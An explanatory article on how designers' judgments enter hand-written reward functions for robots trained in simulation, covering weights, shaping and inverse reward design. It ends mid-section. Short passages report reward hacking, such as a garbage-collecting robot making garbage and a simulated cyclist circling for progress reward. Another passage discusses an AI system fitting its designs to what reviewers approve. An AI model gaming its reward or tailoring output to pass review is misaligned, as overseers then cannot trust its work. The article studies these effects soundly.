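# Human judgments in hand-designed reward functions for agents trained in simulation

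## Reward functions in simulation: how they are written and used

A reward function is a formula that gives an agent a number at each moment of its training, higher when the agent does better by the formula's measure. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Engineers use this method to train legged robots to walk, robot hands to turn objects and programs to play video games. Much of the training takes place in simulation, often without human-written text or recordings of people or animals. But a person usually writes the reward function, deciding what to measure and how much each measurement should count.

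### The training loop

A four-legged robot might be trained in simulation to walk at whatever speed its user sets. At each time step, the simulator holds a state, which consists of the position and velocity of every body part and which feet touch the ground. The agent observes some of this state and chooses an action, typically a target angle for each joint. The simulator then uses physics to compute the state a fraction of a second later, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened.

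A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions, and it is nearly always a neural network. In *SayTap*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for the Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, the network takes in 65 numbers, including the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the commanded speed, and outputs 12 target positions, one for each of the three motors on each leg.

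Training adjusts the network so as to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. In symbols, the quantity to maximize is

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance may vary, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, used a discount of 0.99 at 50 steps a second for a quadruped weighing 270 grams. At that setting a reward one second away counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8 percent.

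The usual algorithm for legged robots is proximal policy optimization. It runs the current policy in many simulated copies of the robot and compares the return after each action with the return predicted by a second network, the critic. It then shifts the policy slightly toward actions whose return exceeded the prediction, and repeats. Flores Alvarez and colleagues ran 4,096 copies at once for about eight hours on one graphics card. That comes to roughly two billion time steps, or fifteen months of uninterrupted walking for a single robot. Training took Tang and colleagues only about 15 minutes.

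Numbers like these are why the training happens in a simulator. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, point out that data from a real robot are expensive to collect, that legged robots fall, and that there is no reliable mechanism for putting them back on their feet at a known starting point. In a simulator, the reward function can also use any quantity the simulator tracks. The SayTap reward, for example, depends on the robot's true forward speed, which the policy does not receive as an input. After training, the reward function is no longer used, and only the network is transferred to the real robot.

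### Why a policy may fail on a real robot

Running on a physical robot a policy that was trained in simulation goes by the name of sim-to-real transfer, and it often goes wrong. Most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and motors as delivering the commanded torque at once. Real links bend, gears have play, motors lag, batteries sag under load and signals arrive late. Contact is especially hard to get right, since real surfaces deform, stick and slip in ways that fast simulators only approximate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the resulting loss for a policy $\pi$ as the difference between its return in the simulator and its return in reality:

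$$G(\pi)=\lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\rvert$$

Training favors whatever behavior earns reward in the simulator, so a policy may reach an excellent simulated score by exploiting a flaw in the physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that running such a policy on a real robot can endanger the robot and people near it. The measure of success can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this an objective gap and gives the example of a robot that inserts a part to the right depth. The simulator counts this as a success, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

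Engineers try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real motors and copying their behavior into the simulator, and by varying the simulated world so that the policy cannot depend on any one version of it. In *CARO*, for example, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) varied the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 1.25 and the load on a quadruped's body from one kilogram below normal to three kilograms above. Engineers also add penalties to the reward for movements that cause no problems in a simulator but may do so on a real machine.

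### One reward function in full

Most reward functions for robots are weighted sums. The designer writes several reward terms, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, and adds them up:

$$r=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

A term is a reward if its weight is positive and a penalty if its weight is negative. Some designers multiply the terms together instead of adding them. Ha and colleagues report that engineers define the terms and tune the weights by hand, and that there are no general rules for choosing the terms.

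The SayTap reward has eight terms, and Tang and colleagues printed a purpose beside each one, which designers seldom do. The robot must move forward or backward at a commanded speed while setting its feet down in a commanded pattern. The pattern is a grid of zeros and ones, in which a one means that a particular foot should be on the ground at that moment. A random generator supplies the patterns during training. When the robot is in use, a language model writes them from requests such as "trot forward slowly".

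| What the term measures | Formula | Weight | Printed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the commanded forward speed, without sideways drift | $e^{-4\left((v_x-\hat v_x)^2+v_y^2\right)}$ | 1 | Task |
| Holding a straight heading | $e^{-4\omega_z^2}$ | −0.5 (see below) | Task |
| Share of the four feet that break the commanded pattern | $\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lvert c_i-\hat c_i\rvert$ | −1 | Task |
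| Change in the motor commands since the last time step | $\sum_{i=1}^{12}(a_{t,i}-a_{t-1,i})^2$ | −0.005 | Sim-to-real |
| Speed at which the body rolls and pitches | $\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2$ | −0.05 | Sim-to-real |
| Vertical speed of the body | $v_z^2$ | −2 | Sim-to-real |
| Number of thighs and calves in contact with something | $\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathbb{1}\{F_i>0.1\}$ | −1 | Natural motion |
| Distance of the hip commands from the default pose | $\sum_{\text{hips}}\lvert a_t\rvert$ | −0.03 | Natural motion |

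Here $v_x$, $v_y$ and $v_z$ are the body's forward, sideways and vertical velocities, and $\omega_x$, $\omega_y$ and $\omega_z$ are its rates of roll, pitch and turning. A hat marks a commanded value. The contact indicator $c_i$ is 1 when foot $i$ is on the ground and 0 otherwise. The policy's output is $a_t$, and $F_i$ is the contact force on a thigh or calf. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

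The negative weight on the second term is probably a misprint. The formula is largest when the robot does not turn, so a negative weight would penalize walking straight, contrary to the stated task. Yang and colleagues give their turning term a weight of +0.5, and the calculation below assumes the same weight for SayTap.

With that correction, the reward for a time step is at most 1.5. If the commanded speed is 1 meter per second and the robot moves at half that, the first term falls from 1 to $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. One foot out of pattern subtracts 0.25, and a body rising at 0.2 meters per second subtracts 0.08. A single calf brushing the ground subtracts 1, which cancels the full reward for matching the commanded speed. Somebody chose that weighting, since the laws of physics don't determine it.

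The exponential in the first two terms is also a choice. It keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which according to Ha and colleagues makes training more stable. But it also gives nearly the same reward for all large errors. A robot that is one meter per second off the commanded speed gets about 0.02, and one that is two off gets almost nothing, so reducing the error from two meters per second to one earns little.

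*HORIZON* (2026) still uses this form and lists fourteen terms for a walking robot. Its weights on vertical speed (−2) and on roll and pitch (−0.05) are the same as those in SayTap and in the work of Yang and colleagues. SayTap took its design from legged gym, a public code base for training walking robots, and Yang and colleagues built on the same code, so the most likely explanation is that all three inherited these weights from what has become a standard table for quadrupeds.

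### Task terms and style terms

A task term rewards what the agent should achieve, such as moving at a commanded speed, while a style term rewards how the agent achieves it, such as lifting one foot at a time. Whether a term counts as task or style depends on how the designer describes the job. Matching a pattern of footfalls would be a style term for a robot whose users care only about reaching a destination, but it is a task term in SayTap because the user asks for the pattern.

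Designers group reward terms differently. Flores Alvarez and colleagues sort theirs into task, posture and style, smoothness and effort, and safety. For a humanoid robot, *SSR* (2026) uses locomotion, foothold and style groups, weighted 1.0, 0.25 and 0.2 respectively. Its locomotion group includes terms for body height and smooth commands, which another designer might well have put under style.

SayTap's stated purposes for its reward terms are incomplete. The penalties on rolling, pitching and vertical motion are labelled "sim-to-real", but elsewhere in the paper Tang and colleagues credit the terms that steady the body with both a smaller gap between simulator and reality and "natural looking gaits". They also switch these penalties off when the robot bounds, a gait in which the front legs and the hind legs move as pairs and the body has to pitch and rise. The designers' idea of a proper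 bound therefore limits when the penalties can protect the transfer to hardware. The team also shaped the robot's movement outside the reward. To get symmetrical motion, they averaged the network's output with its output for a mirror image of the robot's state, and they report that this greatly improved how natural the movement looked.

### The reward and the purpose behind it

A reward function does not always state what its designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed why in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by separating the reward, which the agent maximizes, from what they called fitness, a score by which somebody outside judges the agent's whole life. Reinforcement learning usually merges the two.

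Their demonstration used a simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every time step on which the animal was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, let an agent learn under each for 75,000 time steps and compared the resulting fitness. The best reward function included a small penalty for thirst, which fitness did not count. Under it, a hungry animal received −0.05 when thirsty and −0.01 when not. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food also penalized thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a good deal. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent kept itself supplied with water and ate too seldom.

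The designer wanted the agent to eat and included the thirst penalty because it helped this particular learner do so, but a reader who saw only the winning formula might conclude that the designer cared about thirst.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a simulated bird that searched three corridors for worms it could see only when standing on them. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. When rewarded only for eating worms, the bird ate about 0.000009 per time step, far fewer than the 0.006 eaten by a bird moving at random. When also rewarded for actions it had not taken recently, it ate 0.0745. In a companion experiment where the bird could see the worm, the extra reward brought no benefit once the bird could plan eight or more steps ahead. How much a reward should differ from the designer's goal therefore depends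 on the learner's limits, which is quite relevant to a neural network learning to walk from scratch.

The task of writing a good reward function then becomes an optimization problem of its own. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

$$r_A^{*}=\arg\max_{r_A\in\mathcal{R}_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P(\mathcal{E})}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\{F(h)\}$$

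From the inside out: an agent $A$ learns in an environment $E$ under the reward function $r_A$, and this produces a history $h$, to which the designer's measure $F$ gives a score. Average the score over histories and over the environments the agent may meet, which follow a distribution $P$. The best reward function $r_A^{*}$ is the one, among the candidates $\mathcal{R}_A$, with the highest average. The discount factor belongs to the agent and does not enter $F$. For robots, where only the finished policy matters, a shorter version from *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) fits better:

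$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r} F\big(L(\cdot\,;r)\big)$$

with $L$ the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function and returns a trained agent.

In practice nobody solves this exactly, and people often don't write $F$ down. When Tang and colleagues told their robot "Good news, we are going to a picnic!", it jumped up and down. They judged by eye that the motion expressed the right emotion, although none of the eight terms refers to emotion.

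A reward can differ from the designer's purpose by accident as well as deliberately. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as a proxy for what the designer truly values, because designers make mistakes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise assumes that preferences are too complex to specify exactly. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward through behavior the designer did not want. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a textbook example in which a robot rewarded for collecting garbage makes more garbage to collect.

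A term in a reward function may express a preference, record a fact about a machine or a simulator, help a limited learner, or be an error, and readers can seldom tell which from the formula alone. People chose the eight formulas in the reward for the SayTap walking policy, along with the eight weights, the 4 in the exponents, the force that counts as a collision, and the default pose. They made these choices even though the policy learned without motion recordings and could fairly be described as trained without human data. Such choices may affect the result. When the same team first trained the robot only to follow commanded speeds, it seemed to learn no gait except the trot, and they suspected the reward design in the code libraries they had used. What human judgment do numbers like these reflect, and how much does it affect the trained agent's behavior?

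## When a reward term carries a human judgment

A reward function can include a human judgment that doesn't change the robot's behavior. For example, a designer who dislikes dragging feet may add a penalty for dragging, but the robot might have lifted its feet without it. It therefore helps to have separate words for a judgment's presence in the formula and its effect on behavior.

A reward term *encodes* a judgment if a designer with the same robot and simulator but a different judgment would have written the term differently. A term *transmits* a judgment if including it shifts the trained agent's behavior in the direction the judgment favors.

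### A test for each

A reward term encodes a human judgment if two designers with different tastes would write it differently for the same robot, simulator and job. For example, one designer may like a robot to walk upright while the other doesn't mind a stoop. A number that both would copy from the motor's data sheet encodes no judgment.

A team with different preferences from the SayTap team's might still have copied the same weight of −2 on vertical speed from the standard table. The weight would then reflect the judgment of whoever first wrote the table, and the later team would have judged only that it was good enough to keep.

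The test for transmission is to remove the term, train again and compare the results. The comparison needs a measure other than the term itself, such as the height of the body in meters. It also needs several training runs with the term and several without, because two runs with the same reward can end in different gaits. A second term may have the same effect as the one removed. If either of two penalties would keep the knees apart, removing only one changes nothing, and someone could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

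*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) in effect removes many terms at once. It reports that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, and that a much smaller set was enough for robust walking over rough ground on two robots. The omitted terms may still have carried a human judgment, since a robot trained without them can walk robustly and still look quite different from one trained with them.

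### What the judgment may be about

Reward terms express at least five different things, and a designer would give up each of them for a different reason.

| What the term expresses | Example | What would lead a designer to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Move at the commanded speed | Wanting the robot for another job |
| Care for the machine | Keep the motors below their limits | Stronger motors, or evidence that no damage occurs |
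| A belief about how learning goes | Penalize thirst in an agent whose purpose is eating | A learner that does as well without it |
| A taste | Keep the torso upright | Coming to like another posture |
| A rule of conduct | Obey traffic law, even on an empty road | A change in the law or in moral opinion |

One reward function can serve several purposes. He and Dragan (2021) write in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* that the designer of a self-driving car must balance safety, efficiency, comfort and the law. A single term can also serve more than one, as SayTap's penalty on rolling and pitching does.

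The distinction matters when people disagree about a reward term. An engineer can test whether a penalty protects the gears or whether a bonus speeds up learning, but no experiment can show that it is wrong to prefer an upright posture.

### A torque limit, an upright torso and a bonus for progress

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run in simulation. Their reward includes a penalty for high torque:

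$$-0.01\,\max\big(\lvert\tau\rvert-0.8\,\tau_{\max},\,0\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque at a joint and $\tau_{\max}$ is the most that the motor can deliver. The maximum is a property of the motor, but the 0.8 is a safety margin that somebody chose, and a more cautious designer might have chosen 0.6. The term therefore contains one number that involves no judgment and two that do. Whether the margin affects the agent's behavior depends on the task. If the robot never needs more than 80 percent of its maximum torque, the penalty is always zero and removing it changes nothing.

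The team also tried a reward for keeping the torso upright, largest when gravity points straight down through the body. This term reflects a judgment that upright is better, and a designer who wanted the robot to lean into its turns would not have included it. When the team increased the term's weight, the robot did worse at the rest of its task. They found this unsurprising, since a running body leans and sways. A heavy weight on the term puts the preference for an upright torso ahead of the judgment that the robot should run well.

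A bonus for progress toward a destination usually reflects the designer's belief about how the robot learns. The designer wants the robot to arrive, and rewards steps in the right direction because a robot that explores at random may never get there. Two designers who want the same behavior would write different bonuses if they disagreed about how much help the robot needs to learn it.

Such a bonus can reward behavior nobody wanted. Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in lecture slides by Klassen (2016), rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap. Giving each bonus only once prevents this, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route is best.

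### Potential-based shaping

Shaping is the practice of adding reward for progress so that an agent learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to do it that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which typically estimates how close the state is to success. On each move from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

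$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor from the return. Moving to a state of higher potential generally pays, and moving back costs. A reward for each reduction in the distance to a target, like the one OpenAI gave its robot hand Dactyl, comes close to this form.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

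Each intermediate state's potential appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. The last term vanishes if the final state has potential zero, or if the episode never ends, because $\gamma^T$ approaches zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

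In a simple world with three states, the agent starts in A and can move to B. From B it can return to A or move to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the goal yields 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moving back and forth between A and B forever yields 0. The table compares these two plans under three kinds of added reward.

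| Plan | No added reward | 3 points for each step toward the goal | Potential of 2 in A, 5 in B | Potential of 5 in A, 2 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9 | 14.7 | 7 | 4 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | −2 | −5 |

With the simple bonus, shuttling between A and B scores higher than going directly to the goal. Shuttling collects 3 points on every second move, for a discounted total of 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8, while the direct route totals 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. With potentials of 2 for A and 5 for B, the step from A to B adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, the step back subtracts 3.2, and the step to the goal subtracts 5 from its reward of 10. Both totals are then lower than they would be without any bonus by exactly 2, the potential of the starting state.

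The last column uses a potential that wrongly rates A above B, although B is nearer the goal. Both returns fall by 5, so the direct route's return is still higher by 9. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds however wrong the potential is, as long as every state that ends an episode has potential zero. In robot training, episodes often end when the robot falls over, so a designer who wants the guarantee must set the potential to zero in those states too.

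Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the world, any added reward of another form can make a worse policy look best in some world.

A potential can therefore encode much of what a designer expects about the world. Klassen describes one from the 1999 experiments, for an agent on a grid whose moves succeed 80 percent of the time and otherwise go in a random direction. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. A designer with other expectations would have written a different potential, but if training finds the best policy, those expectations don't affect the agent's behavior.

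### When training stops short of the best policy

Training seldom finds the best policy. It stops when time runs out or the scores level off, and by then it could have reached any of many decent policies. Reward shaping can affect which one it reaches, because shaping changes the course of training.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) considers agents that learn by keeping a table of estimates of how good each action is in each state. It shows that adding a potential to the reward has the same effect on such an agent as adding it to the starting estimates. Shaping of this kind amounts to giving the agent the designer's opinion before learning begins, which experience then corrects. With enough experience, the agent learns the same behavior whatever that opinion was. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*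 (2026) warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, which most robots use.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding the same constant to every potential can affect learning by changing how well shaping guides the agent's exploration, even though the designer's ranking of the states stays the same.

Jeon and colleagues tested this on a complicated robot. They began with a baseline reward for following commanded speeds, with penalties for jerky commands, high torque and falls. They then added three terms that rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 meters, and legs that point forward and match each other. In one version, called direct shaping, the robot earned reward at every step for being in the right posture. In the other, they used the same three formulas as potentials, so the robot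 earned reward only for improving its posture. They trained each version, and the baseline alone, ten times.

All three versions learned to run about equally well. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly, contrary to earlier studies on simpler problems, but its ten runs were more consistent, with about half the variance in final scores of the other two versions.

The robots differed more in how they ran. Their average body height was 0.596 meters with direct shaping, almost exactly the height the team had picked by hand, and 0.639 meters with the same formula used as a potential. The designers' choice evidently has a much stronger effect through the direct term. A strict removal test would also need the height under the baseline reward alone, which the paper doesn't give.

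Robots trained on the baseline tended to run with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this stance kept the robot from toppling sideways early in training, when it fell often, and then persisted. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. This is puzzling in the case of potential-based shaping, which shouldn't alter the best policy.

One explanation is that the baseline training missed better policies. The robots trained with potential-based shaping scored slightly higher than the baseline robots even on the baseline's own reward, so such policies existed, and the added terms led training to them.

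The other answer is that the guarantee did not strictly apply. Training was unstable when the team used the discount in the shaping formula, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the return. The sum then no longer cancels completely:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}0.99^t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)+0.01\sum_{t\ge 1}0.99^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

The leftover sum is a direct reward for good posture at one hundredth of the weight. That is small, but it may be enough to decide between two gaits that otherwise score almost the same. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, the designers' preference for forward-pointing legs reached the robot through a kind of term that, in theory, shouldn't pass on any preference.

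Jeon and colleagues also varied the weights of the added terms from a tenth of their tuned values to ten times as much. With direct shaping, the results were sensitive to the weights, and at high weights the robot held the posture but no longer ran well. With potential-based shaping, changing the weights hardly affected the results, so the team recommends it as easier to tune.

### Why only ratios of weights matter

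Multiplying every weight in a reward function by ten also multiplies every policy's return by ten, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A weight of −2 on vertical speed therefore reflects a judgment only through its ratio to the other weights, which determines, for instance, how much error in following the commanded speed the designer would accept for a steadier body. Even the ratio depends on units. A designer who measured vertical speed in centimeters per second instead of meters per second would need a weight 10,000 times smaller to express the same judgment, because the formula squares the speed.

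Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes nothing in a task that never ends. But if a fall ends the episode, adding a point at every step rewards the robot for staying up, and subtracting one gives it a reason to fall early.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave its best policies unchanged. These include scaling and potential-based shaping. A designer can also redistribute reward among the chance outcomes of an action, so a certain reward of 4 is equivalent to a reward of 0 or 8 decided by a fair coin toss. Rewards for things that can't happen in the simulator can take any value.

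Many algorithms, however, also reward some randomness in the agent's actions to keep it exploring. Skalse and colleagues proved that scale does matter in the standard version of this method, because larger weights make the randomness bonus relatively smaller.

Many rewards lead to the same best behavior, so nobody can infer a designer's wishes from a robot's behavior alone. Two designers who disagree may write different formulas and get robots that behave the same way. Their disagreement may then affect behavior when the world changes. Skalse and colleagues studied rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. They proved that two such rewards that are interchangeable under one set of physical laws can differ arbitrarily for any action whose consequences change under another.

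### A written reward as evidence

When behavior doesn't settle what the designer wanted, the written reward may help. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted only in the situations she had in mind. Their example is a robot that must cross a map to reach a target. The designer expects dirt and grass and prefers that the robot stay off the grass, so she sets the reward weights accordingly, without considering that the map might contain lava.

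The method starts from a model of how designers behave. It assumes that a designer is likelier to write a given reward the better the resulting behavior is, by her own true standards, in the training world:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$, and $w^*$ are the weights that would capture what she wants. The training world is $\tilde M$. A path $\xi$ through it has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass squares crossed, and $\pi$ gives the paths a robot would take under the written weights. Her skill is measured by $\beta$. At zero she writes rewards at random, and larger values mean she more reliably picks a good one.

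Bayes' rule turns this around, from what a designer would write to what she probably wanted:

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features along the robot's paths in training, $P(w^*)$ is the robot's opinion before seeing the reward, and $\tilde Z$ is a normalizing factor that accounts for all the rewards she might have written instead.

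The training map has no lava, so every path there crosses zero lava squares, whatever reward she writes. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. This means the reward gives the robot no information about her opinion of lava, even if the written weight is exactly zero. A robot that took that zero literally would drive straight through lava.

In the experiments, the test map was 5 percent lava. The robot drew several candidates for the true weights from the formula and planned for the worst of them, which generally led it around the lava. This worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square, although it worked less reliably when the designer had built the reward on a program that sorted terrain into known types. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a robot that avoids everything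 unfamiliar would also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold.

The formula is close to a probabilistic version of the encoding test. Both depend on whether a designer with other wishes would have written something else. But inverse reward design counts only wishes that affect behavior during training. If two designers would write different penalties with the same effect on that behavior, the formula assigns the penalties equal probability, so the choice between them gives no evidence about what the designer wanted.

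This reading makes many weights in robot rewards look less like general opinions. SayTap subtracts a full point whenever a calf touches something. The designers might want the same penalty on a heap of rubble, where bracing a shin against a rock could help the robot, but a weight they chose for ordinary walking is weak evidence either way. He and Dragan extend the formula to a designer who revises the reward as new situations come up, and treat each version as evidence about all the situations considered so far.

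The weak point is the model of the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states an assumption shared by the earlier paper, that the designer implicitly knows a true reward. Someone who is still finding out what a good gait looks like may not have one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat errors as independent, but note that real designers may err systematically. Systematic errors seem likely in a field where many teams start from the same table of weights.

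### "No human data, so no human preferences"

These distinctions help with an argument that people might make about agents trained in simulation:

1. The agent learned without text, recordings or demonstrations made by people.
2. An agent can acquire human preferences only from such data.
3. Therefore its behavior reflects no human preferences.

The second premise is false as stated, because a reward function is another channel for human judgment. In the MIT experiment, a person chose a height of 0.60 meters, and the robot learned through the reward function to match it with an error of four millimeters.

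A careful designer could remove most matters of taste by leaving such terms out and rewarding only the goal. The humanoid that walked with a short list of terms suggests that this is feasible. But people would still choose the goal, decide when to stop training, and select which of several trained policies to keep. If a team trains ten policies and keeps the one with the nicest walk, its taste affects the result even though nobody wrote that preference down.

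Another reply is that, by the theorem on shaping, extra terms don't change the best policy if they are potential-based. But training often doesn't find the best policy, and the extra terms often don't have the exact form the theorem requires.

The strongest version of the argument is that a reward function of eight terms holds perhaps a few dozen chosen numbers, whereas a collection of human text holds an enormous amount of information about what people want. This seems right, but it supports the weaker conclusion that the agent's behavior reflects few human preferences, mostly about the task at hand. Those few can still be important, since one number can determine a robot's posture for as long as it is in use.

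The first premise can also fail, though less noticeably. If someone tunes the reward weights while watching videos of earlier policies, the weights reflect that person's reactions to the behavior, even though nobody recorded those reactions.

### Preferences and models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a proposal about AI safety, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant drew on a related idea when they asked researchers to put more effort into advanced AI systems that don't model people. They use "human models" to mean, roughly, what a system learns about human approval, choices or thinking, including models built to serve human preferences.

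Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that a system's work is harder to check when the system models people. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and the plans look good to reviewers. That is decent evidence that the plans are good if the system has no information about people, but weaker evidence if it has learned what reviewers approve of, because it may have fitted the plans to them. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes. A programming error is more dangerous in a system that models how people can be fooled, and a flipped sign could make a system that represents human values pursue the opposite. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

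They think an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But they do not claim it would be free of human influence, since even seemingly independent tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in ...". They concede that having people check the system's output creates a weaker form of the original problem. If reviewers reject bad-looking designs and engineers then adjust the system, the whole process drifts toward designs that get past the reviewers. The same problem arises when engineers tune a reward by watching the robot.

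Avoiding human models also has drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it's hard to specify a useful task completely without referring to what people want. Close supervision also gives a system an incentive to learn about its supervisors, so a strict ban on human models could rule out some of the supervision that makes a system safe.

Their proposal depends on a distinction, missing from the "no human data" argument, between containing a person's preference and having a model of that person. A thermostat set to 20 degrees contains somebody's preference, but it has no model of that person and couldn't predict what temperature they would like in August. The MIT robot likewise holds its body near the height its designers chose, but nothing in its training would enable it to predict what they would think of a crouch. A system may also predict people very well without sharing any of their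 preferences.

SayTap combines a language model trained on human text with a walking policy. The language model inferred from news of a picnic that the robot should jump, while the policy only received a pattern of footfalls and followed it. The designers' tastes shaped how the policy moved, but the policy didn't need any information about the designers.

Inverse reward design, by contrast, gives the robot a model of its designer. The model is tiny, with a single number for her skill and a guess at what she wants, but it steers the robot around the lava. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather avoid this kind of model.

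## Energy terms

Many reward functions for robots include a penalty on energy use. This term seems to depend less on personal judgment than others do, because energy is a physical quantity and hardly anyone wants a robot to waste it. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) reported that a four-legged robot trained to move forward while using little energy will walk, trot and bounce much as animals do, although nobody specified a gait. If so, part of what people call natural movement may come from physics and not from a designer's taste. But the result depends on what counts as energy and on many other choices.

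### What counts as energy

A motor that applies a torque $\tau$ to a joint turning at speed $\dot q$ delivers the mechanical power $\tau\dot q$. The power is positive when the motor pushes the joint the way it is already turning and negative when the motor brakes the joint, as happens in a knee when the body lands. If one joint pushes at 50 watts while another brakes at 30, the robot's power use is 20 watts if the formula adds the signed values, 50 if it counts only positive power, and 80 if it adds the absolute values.

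| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example | Assumption about braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed power | $\sum_j \tau_j\dot q_j$ | 20 W | The robot recovers all the braking energy |
| Positive power | $\sum_j \max(\tau_j\dot q_j,\,0)$ | 50 W | Braking is free, but the robot recovers nothing |
| Absolute power | $\sum_j \lvert\tau_j\dot q_j\rvert$ | 80 W | Braking costs as much as pushing |
| Squared torque | $\sum_j \tau_j^2$ | Depends on the torques | Torque costs the same whether the joint pushes, brakes or holds still |

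Fu and colleagues use signed power. A robot moving at steady speed on level ground has as much energy at the end of a full stride as at the start, so the signed total over the stride equals the energy lost to impacts, slipping and friction. The positive work of swinging a leg hard and the negative work of braking it cancel in this total, whereas both would add to a total of absolute power.

In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) chose absolute power because motors do not recover energy when they brake. That is a good reason to reject signed power, but it supports positive power equally well, since that counts braking as zero. The energy used in braking depends on the motor and its electronics.

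Squared torque is not energy, but it is roughly proportional to motor heating, which the power formulas miss. A robot holding a deep crouch delivers no mechanical power, yet its motors draw current and heat up. Some designers therefore penalize both power and torque. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023) did so in *Rotating without Seeing*, for a robot hand that turns objects by touch. They say the penalty on absolute power makes the fingers move more smoothly, so a term with an energy formula may be included for reasons other than saving energy.

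To compare machines of different sizes, engineers divide power by weight times speed, which gives the cost of transport:

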